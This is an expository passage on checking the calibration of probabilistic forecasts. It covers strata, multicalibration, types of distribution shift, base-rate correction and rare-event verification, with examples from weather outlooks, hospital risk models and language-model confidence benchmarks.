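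If a model is calibrated within every stratum, it stays calibrated however the mix of strata changes. To see why, take all the answers to which it gives some probability *p* in the new setting. Let *w*₁ be the share of those answers that come from the first stratum, *w*₂ the share from the second, and so on, so that the shares add up to 1. Within each stratum a fraction *p* of the answers are right. The fraction right overall is therefore

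*w*₁*p* + *w*₂*p* + … = *p*(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …) = *p*

The shares drop out here, but not in the example with A and B, where the sum is 70% of one share plus 90% of the other and can be anything from 70% to 90%, depending on the shares.

Real models are never exactly calibrated, but the result still holds approximately. If the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most 3 points in every stratum, it is at most 3 points in any mix of them, because an average can't exceed its largest value. But a user whose questions all come from a stratum with a 10-point gap faces that full gap, whatever the pooled figure was.

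The argument applies only to calibration. The Brier score and AUROC still change with the mix. If the island forecaster moved permanently to the warm island, the forecasts would stay calibrated, but AUROC would fall from 0.84 to 0.5.

It also assumes that the developer has tested every stratum and that accuracy within each one has not changed. A test in English and French can't show how accurate a model is in Swahili. And if Parliament rewrites the tax code, a model trained on the old code may still assign 90% confidence to answers that are now mostly wrong, even though the questions look the same.

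Errors can also cancel out within a stratum if it mixes different kinds of task. "Medical questions", for example, covers both exam questions and questions that patients ask.

### Multicalibration

Computer scientists use the term *multicalibration* for calibration within every group on a chosen list. They first proposed it for fairness, to protect groups of people for whom predictions were systematically wrong even though they were right on average across the whole population. The groups may overlap, so a question about drug regulation can count as both medical and legal.

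Since no finite sample will show perfect calibration in every group, the definition includes a tolerance. The version that Fedorova and colleagues use limits the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency within each group. The limit is looser for smaller groups, so small groups get a much weaker guarantee. A group with 1% of the cases is allowed a hundred times the average squared gap allowed for the whole population, which means its typical gap can be ten times as wide.

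A model could be calibrated on medical questions and on Swahili questions but badly overconfident on medical questions in Swahili, because underconfidence on the other questions in each group offsets the error. To rule that out, the list of groups has to include the combination.

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) connected this idea to distribution shift in *Universal adaptability*. Suppose researchers know who died among the people in one survey and want the death rate in a population with a different mix of ages and incomes. The usual method gives more weight to survey members who resemble the new population, so researchers must calculate new weights for each population. Kim and colleagues proved that a single predictor fitted to the survey can do almost as well for any population, if its average error is close to zero under every set of weights in a chosen class. Its extra error is at most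 the error left after fitting plus a term for how badly the class describes the real shift.

The test used two American health surveys with about 20,000 people each. In the first, 27.7% died within 15 years, compared with 17.6% in the second, so using the first figure for the second population gave an error of 10.1 percentage points. An ordinary predictor reduced the error to 1.1 points and a multicalibrated one to 0.5. But for people aged 18 to 24, of whom only 2.2% died, the multicalibrated predictor was off by 1.8 points, slightly more than the naive figure.

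The guarantee covers only the average outcome in the new population, so 70% forecasts may not come true 70% of the time there. It assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. It also depends on the chosen class of weights. In another test, on voting, a predictor fitted with one class made considerable errors when the shift was of a different kind.

Later papers extend the result. *HappyMap* (2023) covers individual predictions and their uncertainty as well as averages. A theorem in *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) shows that multicalibration itself can carry over to a population with a different mix of inputs. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) also allows the relation between inputs and outcomes to change, by defining groups on both together. But the groups must be rich enough to describe the change,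 which is hard for a developer to ensure before knowing what the change will be.

### Rain over tropical Africa

Rain forecasts for northern tropical Africa show how much strata can differ in practice. In *Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts of precipitation for northern tropical Africa*, Walz, Knippertz and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of forecasting the next day's rain between the equator and 18° north. They divided the land into one-degree boxes, used satellite estimates adjusted with rain gauges as the truth, and scored forecasts from December 2010 to November 2019. Their reference forecast was how often it had rained in the same calendar month in earlier years, so it followed the local climate, much as Hamill and Juras recommend.

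The year is split into five seasons based on the rains. Season and region have to be considered together because July to September is the main rainy season in the Sahel but a short dry season on the Guinea coast.

In those months the European centre's ensemble, without statistical correction, did worse than the reference in the earlier years and about as well in the later ones. Its skill varied widely within the region. It was clearly positive in Senegal and Mauritania and around the border of Chad and Sudan, but negative along the Guinea coast and in Gabon and southern Cameroon, where showers are local and brief. In Ghana, for example, the monthly average would have been a better forecast than the ensemble.

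A statistical correction removed the large losses on the coast, but it made the forecasts worse in the highlands of Guinea and Sierra Leone and in the far west of Ethiopia. A neural network trained on recent rainfall and other weather data did much better, beating the reference by up to 40% in some places. The network and a blend that included it were the best methods in all five seasons, though western Ethiopia remained difficult to forecast.

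Such differences arise partly because the same clue can point to opposite outcomes in different places. Walz and colleagues found that heavy rain in the north tended to follow cooler air about 1.5 km up, probably because the cool, moist monsoon layer had arrived. In the south, it tended to follow warmer air at that height. A rule that ignored location would average the two relationships and lose most of the information.

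Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, compared three AI weather models with the European physics-based ensemble across Africa. They split the results by season, elevation and whether an area was wet or dry, because a few rainy regions dominate the continental average and can hide failures elsewhere. They also repeated the analysis with three rainfall datasets.

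With one of these datasets, all but one of the models scored worse on the continental average than a forecast of the usual climate. The poor scores came from dry areas, where the dataset has known flaws. In wet areas, where rain matters most, the models beat the climate forecast, and the AI models beat the physics-based model.

### Hard and easy questions

Difficulty is one of the most important ways to split results for language models. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to answer six sets of questions and state probabilities for their answers. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% correct.

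The nine-point gap depends on the mix of questions, and the final data included 2,503 true-or-false trivia questions but only 86 logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles and when judging whether a given answer was false. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

Subject areas differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty but little else. Each question gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the person's age at death, then gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official American life tables give the real probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models were 34.2% confident on average but had a 9.6% chance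 of being right. When it had to be within 20 years, they were 80.5% confident and had a 92.0% chance.

Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it varies less than accuracy does. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of three kinds of question, with a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being right, and its confidence moves only half as far from 50%, to 30%, 50% and 70%. The model is 20 points overconfident on the hard questions and 20 points underconfident on the easy ones, but its average confidence equals its average accuracy.

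Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will show the effect if we sort cases by a difficulty that the forecaster couldn't see. Ann's daily forecast of a 20% chance of rain is too low in a month when it rains on 30% of days and too high in one when it rains on 10%. In LifeEval, though, the allowed margin is written in the question, so the models had the information they needed to lower their confidence but didn't use enough of it.

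Some models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much more than others. Michael and colleagues compared five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with six ordinary chat models. For each ten-point increase in the difficulty of a LifeEval question, overconfidence grew by about 1.7 points for the reasoning models and 7.3 points for the chat models. The confidence of one chat model, Claude Haiku 3, hardly changed with difficulty.

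In the pooled results, the reasoning models' confidence (53.5%) almost matched their chance of being right (54.2%), partly because overconfidence and underconfidence cancelled out. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may adjust their confidence better to difficulty. LifeEval is an unusual task, and the models may have seen the life tables in training.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

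ConfidenceBench, a test that ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Confidence Bench*, covers newer models and splits questions by the reason a model might be wrong. It has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- calculations in which one rounding error gives a wrong answer
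- the exact word at a given place in a well-known book
- facts the model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

Nearly all of the fifteen models were accurate and well calibrated on the calculations. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models gave 25% as their confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but were right considerably more often, perhaps because some wrong options were less plausible than the right one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst Brier score, was severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and exact words but slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of the two best scores, was underconfident in all four categories.

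The overall ranking needs the same caution as any pooled Brier score. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but the first got 76.0% of the questions right and the second 82.7%. Compared with a forecaster who always stated the model's own accuracy, the first had a skill of about 44% and the second about 28%. (ffrench-Constant and colleagues don't report skill, but it follows from their table.)

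A human volunteer's results show the two-islands effect. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105, with accuracies of 88% on calculations, 92% on spatial questions, 56% on exact words and 28% on the unknowable. That is a skill of about 50% against a single reference for the whole test, but only about a third against a separate reference for each category. The difference came from knowing which categories were hard. Both skill figures are rough, because the four accuracies average 66% while the paper gives 70.5% overall.

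With 50 questions in a category, sampling error alone can shift a model's accuracy by more than ten points. The researchers ran each question three times, but this doesn't add new questions. Results in the exact-word category are also harder to interpret because several models refused to answer, mainly because of copyright.

### Who chooses the strata, and what they cost

Checking calibration stratum by stratum can miss problems in strata that nobody thought to list. Michael and colleagues and ffrench-Constant and colleagues both used questions in English, so neither study could find a problem that appears only in other languages. Such a problem may well exist, since *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that LLaMA3, a model trained mainly for English, was calibrated only in English. Aya, which was designed to be multilingual, was overconfident in every language.

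Developers have an incentive to choose strata that make their models look good, or not to look for strata where they perform badly. Users and regulators may care about different strata. Fedorova and colleagues distinguish strata where calibration matters in its own right, such as medical questions, from strata that are useful because they reveal errors, such as answers with hesitant reasoning. The second kind can help improve calibration in the first. When they corrected confidence using only features of the reasoning, calibration also improved across topics.

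Evaluators should choose the strata before seeing the results. If they test a perfectly calibrated system on a hundred strata at the usual 5% level, about five will fail by chance, and someone who searches long enough can find a stratum to support almost any criticism or praise of the system. Users also need to be able to tell which stratum their question belongs to before they know the answer.

Each further split leaves less data in each group. Ten subjects, ten languages, three levels of difficulty and ten bands of confidence make 3,000 cells, so a test with 30,000 questions averages ten per cell. Hamill and Juras warn that a base rate estimated from the same few cases used to score the forecasts fits those cases too well, which makes forecasts compared with it look less skilful than they are. Nath and colleagues had so few wet areas above 2,000 metres that they couldn't tell whether one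 apparent success of the physics-based model there was real.

Meteorologists pool cases they have reason to think are alike. Nath and colleagues combined places in the same climate zone to fit their corrections, but noted that this is doubtful where the climate changes sharply, as in the Ethiopian Highlands. Hamill and Juras grouped American locations by how often it rained, regardless of where they were. Six classes were enough, since dividing them further barely changed the score. An AI developer could likewise split the results into smaller groups until further splits stop changing the score, though with too little data it may be impossible to tell whether they have stopped.

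## What changes when deployment differs from the test data

Judging each stratum separately protects users when the mix of strata changes, but not when something changes within a stratum. A shift's effect on a system's confidence depends on which part of the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* be what a system sees, such as a weather map or a question, and *y* the outcome, such as rain or the right answer. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), which is how often each combination of input and outcome occurs. There are two ways to split that distribution:

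P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* given *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* given *y*)

Each kind of shift changes one of these factors.

| | What changes | What stays the same | Weather case | AI case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(*x*), the mix of inputs | P(*y* given *x*) | A service starts forecasting for new towns | Users start typing in capitals |
| Label shift | P(*y*), the base rate | P(*x* given *y*) | A warmer decade has more warm seasons | A disease becomes more common |
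| Concept shift | P(*y* given *x*) | Possibly P(*x*) | A new rain gauge catches drizzle that the old one missed | A new law changes the right answer to an old question |

Covariate shift doesn't affect calibration if the system's probabilities were right for every kind of input, for the same reason that forecasts calibrated within each stratum stay calibrated when the mix of strata changes. In practice, a system usually fits common inputs better than rare ones, so calibration gets worse when the rare ones become common. Discrimination can get better or worse, because the new inputs may be easier or harder.

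Label shift damages calibration but does not change AUROC, because it changes how common positive cases are without changing what positive or negative cases look like. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a medical classifier during an outbreak. Sick patients have the same symptoms as before, but a patient with those symptoms is now more likely to have the disease.

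There is no such guarantee under concept shift. If the shift reverses the relation between a predictor and the outcome, calibration and discrimination both fail. If it makes the outcome more frequent by a similar amount across all cases, the forecasts may still rank cases as well as before.

The same event can be a different kind of shift for different systems, depending on their inputs and training data. In tropical Africa, heavy rain tends to follow cooler air in the north and warmer air in the south. Moving a forecasting rule from north to south is a concept shift if the rule uses only air temperature. The move is only a covariate shift if the rule also uses location and its developers fitted it to data from both regions.

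### Seasonal outlooks in a warmer decade

Each month, the US Climate Prediction Center issues outlooks for temperature and precipitation in coming seasons. *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) checked four years of these outlooks for 102 areas of the country. They covered seasons beginning from about two weeks to about a year after the forecast.

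For each area, the forecasters gave the chances that the season would be cool, near-normal or warm, and that it would be dry, near-normal or wet. The category limits divided the years 1961–90 into equal thirds. A forecaster with no further information would give each category a 1/3 chance, and this was by far the most common forecast.

The later years turned out warmer and wetter. For the nearest season, the forecasters gave a warm season an average chance of 35%, but 49% of seasons were warm. They gave a cool season 32%, and about 25% were cool. In precipitation forecasts made up to two and a half months ahead, the average chance of a wet season was 34%, but about 47% were wet. Wilks scored the outlooks with the ranked probability score, a version of the Brier score for ordered categories, and found very low skill compared with always giving each category a 1/3 chance.

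He thought that verdict was too pessimistic. The line he drew through the reliability diagram for warm seasons rose steeply. When forecasters gave a 25% chance of a warm season, about 30% of seasons were warm, and when they gave 50%, about 77% were. A single score couldn't show that the outlooks had lost their calibration but kept their resolution. They would still have worked well for anyone who used them to tell likelier warm seasons from less likely ones.

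For temperature, this held at every range, out to a year ahead. Precipitation outlooks had useful resolution only for the first few months, and in the north-central and northeastern states they were probably of no use. The forecasts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. The seasons overlap, and the 102 areas are far from independent because a national map typically has three or fewer main features.

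Wilks compares someone who took the outlooks at face value to a gambler who doesn't know that one of two dice has a second six in place of its three. The throws average 7.5 instead of 7, so all the gambler's calculations are slightly off. By the time the study appeared, the center had recognized the problem and begun to account for the changing climate in its outlooks.

Forecasters who know about a shift may still correct for too little of it. In *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, Barnston, Li and colleagues (2010) checked the near-global forecasts of the International Research Institute for Climate and Society from 1997 to 2008. Its forecasters had raised their probabilities of warmth, partly in response to an earlier check. In the tropics they gave a warm season an average chance of 43%, but 68% of seasons were warm. Their probabilities were too low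 partly because their computer models still used outdated greenhouse gas levels.

The measured skill depends heavily on the reference forecast. The tropical forecasts of warm seasons had a Brier skill of 20% relative to a constant forecast of 1/3, but the same figures imply a skill of about −25% relative to a constant forecast of 68%. Nobody could have known the 68% in advance, though Barnston and colleagues suggest that an average of the most recent ten years would have tracked the warming better. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the overall level, was a modest 0.62.

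Barnston and colleagues also dealt with a small change in the observing system. They had to join two rainfall datasets, and because the older one varied less, the limits between dry, normal and wet for the 1961–90 base period shifted slightly. A season near a limit could change category even if the weather was the same.

### Correcting for a known change of base rate

Under pure label shift there is an exact correction. It is easiest to derive with odds, which are a probability divided by one minus itself, so that 1/3 becomes odds of 1/2. By Bayes' theorem,

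odds of *y* given *x* = [P(*x* given *y*) / P(*x* given not *y*)] × base-rate odds of *y*

Label shift leaves the part in brackets unchanged. Therefore

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose the base rate of warm seasons rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The base-rate odds double from 1/2 to 1, so every forecast's odds double too. A stated probability of 1/3 has odds of 1/2, which become 1, or a probability of 1/2. A stated probability of 1/2 has odds of 1, which become 2, or a probability of 2/3. Because all the odds double, the forecasts stay in the same order.

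*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows with simulated data that even the best possible classifier for the old base rate is miscalibrated at the new one, so it too needs this correction.

The formula doesn't correct errors that existed before the shift. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error measured in log odds stays the same size when the base rate changes. The error in percentage points can still grow. For example, if a system gives a probability of 1/3 when it should give 1/4, doubling the odds changes these to 50% and 40%, and the error grows from about 8 percentage points to 10.

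### Whether the outlooks fit the formula

Wilks didn't apply this formula, but his results allow a rough test of it. Raising the base rate of warm seasons from 33% to 49% multiplies the odds by about 1.9.

| Stated chance of a warm season | Share that were warm (Wilks's fitted line) | Share the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 39% |
| 33% | 46% | 49% |
| 40% | 58% | 56% |
| 50% | 77% | 66% |

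The formula has to be close in the middle because it uses the observed base rate, but it is too flat at the ends. One reason is that it assumes the forecasts were calibrated for the old climate, while these forecasters seem to have been too timid. In spring, the one season when 1995–98 looked much like 1961–90, the observed line was almost as steep, so the warming can't explain the steepness.

The formula also assumes that warm seasons came with the same clues as before. Its predictions are less accurate when Wilks splits the results by one important clue, the temperature of the tropical Pacific, which is high during El Niño and low during La Niña. The average stated chance of a warm season was 34% or 35% whether the Pacific was warm, near normal or cool, so the formula predicts that about 49% of seasons would be warm in each case. In fact, 48% were warm when the Pacific was warm, 39% when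 it was near normal, and 62% when it was cool.

Four years contain only a few such episodes, so some of this is probably chance. But it looks more like concept shift than label shift, since a cool Pacific was no longer followed by the same conditions as in the older records. Barnston and colleagues describe something similar in the early global forecasts, where forecasters raised the chance of cool seasons because of La Niña, but most seasons were still warm.

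### When the new base rate is unknown

The correction needs a new base rate, and forecasters in 1995 didn't have one. Under label shift, an older method can estimate it from new cases whose outcomes are still unknown. The method starts with the old base rate, corrects every prediction, takes the average of the corrected predictions as the new base rate, and repeats until the base rate settles. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) found in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that this method rivals newer ones, provided that the probabilities are calibrated first. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also warns that calibration is needed, because modern classifiers are often overconfident.

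The method would probably not have fixed the seasonal outlooks. Forecasts that seldom move far from 1/3 contain little information about the base rate, so a tiny change in their average can lead to a very different estimate. The method also relies on the inputs changing when the base rate does. If warm seasons start to follow the same Pacific conditions more often, the inputs won't show the change.

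### Neural networks on altered inputs

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large study to compare how distribution shift affects the confidence of neural networks. It tested networks trained to recognize images, distorting the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew.

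They also tried temperature scaling, a common correction that developers fit on ordinary images. It worked on ordinary and slightly distorted images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the corrected network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.049 on the median distorted version, but 0.18 or more on the worst quarter. Averaging ten separately trained networks, which resembles a weather ensemble, did better, with an ECE of 0.037 on the median version and 0.11 or more on the worst quarter.

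In another test, the networks predicted clicks on online advertisements, and the researchers scrambled some of the inputs at random. The correction made calibration worse here, with a median ECE of 0.113, compared with 0.097 without it. Ovadia and colleagues split the Brier score and found that most of the deterioration came from the reliability term. The seasonal outlooks failed in the same way, although for a different reason.

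These networks were tiny by current standards. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites later work in which larger models trained on more data tended to be more accurate and better calibrated on shifted data.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports tests of Laya, a model that makes decisions about text. Putting the text in capitals, which doesn't change the right answer, cut Laya's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. On capitalized text, a correction fitted on normal text reduced that error to 0.169, while one fitted on capitalized text reduced it to 0.116. Maya-v1, a fine-tuned model, had an error of only 0.056 on normal text but 0.202 on capitalized text, so its advantage over uncorrected Laya shrank by about half.

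Improvements in calibration can partly carry over to new material. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a way to train language models on mathematics problems to state better confidence. The models also became better calibrated than the alternatives on science and trivia questions, although clear errors remained. But *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes a correction based on token probabilities that worked well only on questions like those used to fit it. On a different kind of mathematics question, it did worse than no correction.

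### The same questions under different settings

A system's confidence can also change when its inputs and the right answers stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) examines what happens when an operator changes the settings a model runs with.

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It is a little like asking the Denver forecasters for a temperature range. For a multiple-choice test, the simplest version works like this:

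1. Take questions with known answers, and note the probability that the model gave to each right answer.
2. Find the cut-off that 90% of those probabilities reach, with a small adjustment for sample size.
3. For a new question, list every option whose probability reaches the cut-off.

Coverage is the share of sets that contain the right answer. It will be at least 90% on average, however bad the model is, because a bad model produces larger sets. This guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference.

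Changing a model's temperature or quantization can make its prediction set miss the right answer. Temperature controls how strongly the model favors its top choices, and quantization stores the model's numbers more coarsely to save memory. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and the set includes every option above a 20% cut-off. The set contains the first two options. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to about 83%, 14%, 2% and 1%. The set then contains only the first option, so it misses the right answer if that was the second.

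Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small language models on four sets of questions, with twelve combinations of the two settings. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, coverage averaged 90.2% when they found the cut-off under the same settings they then used. With the same models and questions, coverage averaged 63.9% when they found the cut-off under different settings, and 50.8% for the worst choice of settings.

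These figures are for a low temperature, where the effect was strongest. Averaged over all four temperatures, coverage fell only to 84.2%. Coverage also varied widely between tests and models. On a simpler text classification test, average coverage under mismatched settings ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another, so an operator couldn't have predicted whether coverage would be too low or too high. The audit covers only small models and questions with a fixed list of answers, so it doesn't measure the effect in leading models writing free text. An operator who never changes the settings avoids the problem.

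Doula and Mühlhäuser distinguish this from dataset shift, since P(*x*, *y*) stays the same. But for someone who sees only the stated probability, it works like concept shift, because outcomes given the same probability now occur at a different frequency. A weather service has a similar problem when it replaces its forecasting model, because the old model's record doesn't describe the new one.

### A hip-fracture model at new hospitals

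Hospitals are a good place to check a model's confidence because they record what happened to the patients. In *External validation of machine learning models for estimation of mortality*, Mosfeldt, Jørgensen and colleagues (2026) applied three models they had developed on 1,186 hip-fracture patients to 5,055 patients at two hospitals in Stockholm. Within a year, 27% of the Stockholm patients died, compared with 32% of the original group.

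| Model | Average stated risk of death within a year | Calibration slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 38% | 1.09 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 18% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Linear model | 35% | 0.14 | 0.74 |

The calibration slope is 1 when the predicted risks are spread out by the right amount, and lower when they are too extreme. The three models ranked patients almost equally well, but on average one greatly underestimated risk and the other two greatly overestimated it. The linear model's predictions were also far too extreme. A hospital that looked only at AUROC would have had little reason to choose one model over another.

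The best model, the boosted trees, ranked patients well and had a slope close to 1, but its average stated risk was 38%, which was 11 points too high. The fall in the death rate from 32% to 27% doesn't fully explain this, because correcting for it only lowers a stated 38% to about 33%. If fewer deaths had been the only change, the average stated risk should have fallen below 32% instead of rising, because fewer patients would have looked like the ones who die.

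Mosfeldt and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of patients rather than to a change in how the risk factors work. The slope does suggest that the factors' relative importance stayed the same. But if only the mix had changed, and the model had been calibrated on the original patients, its average predicted risk in Stockholm would have matched the death rate there. It seems more likely that Stockholm patients had a lower risk of death than original patients with the same recorded details. Care may have been better, or the details may have meant something different. For example, the Stockholm records lacked the mobility score that the model uses, so the researchers constructed one from other information.

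A model's risk estimates can be too high or too low at a new hospital. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* (2026) reports that a model for patients having aortic repairs was almost perfectly calibrated at the hospital where it was developed. At another hospital, it still ranked patients well but underestimated their risk so much that its predicted odds had to be multiplied by about five to correct them.

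A model can also perform worse when the base rate stays about the same. In *Predictors of 30-day hospitalization in patients with worsening heart failure* (2026), two hospitals had similar readmission rates, but the model's AUROC fell from 0.73 at the first to 0.65 at the second, and its calibration also got worse. The second hospital had only 127 patients, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

Tuning a model locally doesn't necessarily make its scores comparable across sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each of the four US health systems in the study had tuned the model on its own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have had to respond to scores of 14 or more in one health system and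 37 or more in another. AUROC also varied, from 0.82 to 0.92, so the health systems differed in more than their base rates of sepsis.

### Why familiar inputs can be the most misleading

Accuracy depends only on which answer a model ranks first, so either accuracy or calibration can change without the other changing. Suppose a model is 80% confident and 80% accurate, and is then given harder questions on which it is 60% accurate. If its confidence also falls to 60%, it is still calibrated. In the four-option example, lowering the temperature raised the top answer's probability from 60% to 83% without changing which answer ranked first, so it changed calibration but not accuracy.

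*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to small, fast decision models, says that calibration generally degrades faster than accuracy under shift. It supports this with a worked example of label shift, where calibration is bound to suffer. But Laya's accuracy fell by 18 points on capitals, while its calibration error rose by 9. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but this result suggests that the pattern isn't general.

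A system computes its confidence from the input, so if the input looks the same, the confidence will be the same, whatever has changed in the world. That is why the model trained on the old tax code, in the previous section's example, stays 90% confident. With a strange input there is at least a chance that confidence will fall, or that a filter comparing new inputs with the training data will flag it. (Even that is uncertain. Ovadia and colleagues found that most of their networks trained on handwritten digits remained highly confident when shown images that weren't digits at all.)

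The seasonal outlooks were furthest off during La Niña, even though it had occurred many times in 1961–90 and forecasters had good records of what usually followed. They gave warm seasons an average chance of 34% during La Niña, but 62% of those seasons were warm. A filter for unusual inputs would probably not have flagged those months.

Wilks could measure the gap because the center had a temperature record for every area and season. Medical researchers often have outcomes too, but many don't use them to check calibration. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (2026), a review of AI systems for predicting sepsis and related complications after major abdominal surgery, found an explicit calibration analysis in only 9 of 45 studies.

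## Rare and extreme events

In March 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began forecasting tornadoes twice a day for eighteen districts in the central and eastern United States. Over three months, 96.6% of his forecasts were right. After Finley published his results, G. K. Gilbert replied that anyone could have scored 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) treats the argument that followed as the start of serious work on forecast verification.

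CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research body, gives the counts:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's 28 correct warnings and 72 false alarms left him with 44 fewer correct forecasts than if he had always said "no tornado". A forecaster graded on accuracy does best by forecasting a tornado only when one is more likely than not, which almost never happens.

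But Finley's forecasts contained real information. Tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings and only 0.9% of his other forecasts. His critics proposed scores that would give him credit for this:

- Gilbert left out the 2,680 easy cases and divided the 28 hits by the 123 occasions when a tornado was forecast or occurred, which gives 0.23. Weather services still use this score, now called the critical success index.
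- Gilbert also subtracted the hits expected by luck, which gives 0.22. This is the equitable threat score that Hamill and Juras used.
- The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught (55%) and subtracted the share of quiet periods in which he raised a false alarm (3%), which gives 0.52.
- The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a score that comes to 0.14.

If we treat Finley's forecasts as probabilities of 100% and 0%, their Brier skill against the base rate is about −90%. If he had said 28% and 0.9% instead, it would have been 14%. This equals Doolittle's score, which measures the skill the forecasts would have after perfect relabelling. Like Cara in the earlier example, Finley had mainly overstated his certainty. Even this criticism is a little unfair, because he had only called conditions "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes and turned this into yes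 or no when he checked the results.

The same arithmetic applies to any AI system that looks for something rare. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a system that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

### How many cases it takes

Stated probabilities avoid the trap that Finley fell into, but checking them takes a lot of data when the event is rare. Suppose a forecaster states a probability *p* and the true probability is *q*. The number of independent forecasts needed to notice the difference is roughly

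*n* = [(1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − *p*)]²

The 1.96 sets the chance of wrongly faulting a calibrated forecaster at 5% (in a two-sided test), and the 0.84 sets the chance of catching an error of this size at 80%.

| Stated chance | True chance | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | about 20 |
| 1% | 2% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 3,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | about 100,000 |

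The number of events matters, not the number of forecasts. In both the second and last rows, we would expect about 10 events if the stated chance were right and about 20 if the true chance were twice that.

Errors at high confidence are rare events too. If a model's answers at 99% confidence are wrong 2% of the time instead of 1%, a developer needs about 1,000 of them to notice. ConfidenceBench, with 200 questions, is too small for this. Testing a claim of 99.99% confidence would take about 100,000 checked answers.

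People tend to read too much into an absence of errors. A model that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without an error, so 300 correct answers are only just enough to make a 1% error rate implausible.

All these figures assume independent cases. But tornadoes come in outbreaks, and a model that has learned one point of tax law incorrectly will get every question about it wrong, so samples in practice usually need to be larger.

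### Storm formation in the Atlantic

Weather services can't make more storms to test their forecasts on, so they pool cases from several years and across a wide region, and publish the number of cases behind each result.

Every six hours, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center list areas of disturbed weather and give each a chance, in steps of 10%, of becoming a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven. In *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) checked 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day forecasts were generally well calibrated, although storms formed slightly more often than stated when the stated chance was 70–90%. The seven-day forecasts were too low when the stated chance was 10–30% and better calibrated at higher probabilities.

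The 664 forecasts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the season had only 13 tropical storms and forecasters can assess the same disturbance up to 28 times in seven days. A chance hit or miss on one storm can therefore shift several points on the reliability diagram.

Over 2023–25, the two-day forecasts were still well calibrated, but the seven-day forecasts were too low at most probabilities, not just the lowest ones. A forecaster with only one season's data might have corrected only the low probabilities, which is a good reason to pool years. Adding years before 2023 would have mixed two products, because the longer outlook went from five days to seven that year.

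The reliability diagrams in the National Hurricane Center's *Verification Report 2025 Preview* show the total number of forecasts and the share in each probability bin, so readers can see which points rest on few cases. The center treats the whole Atlantic as one region and checks the eastern North Pacific separately.

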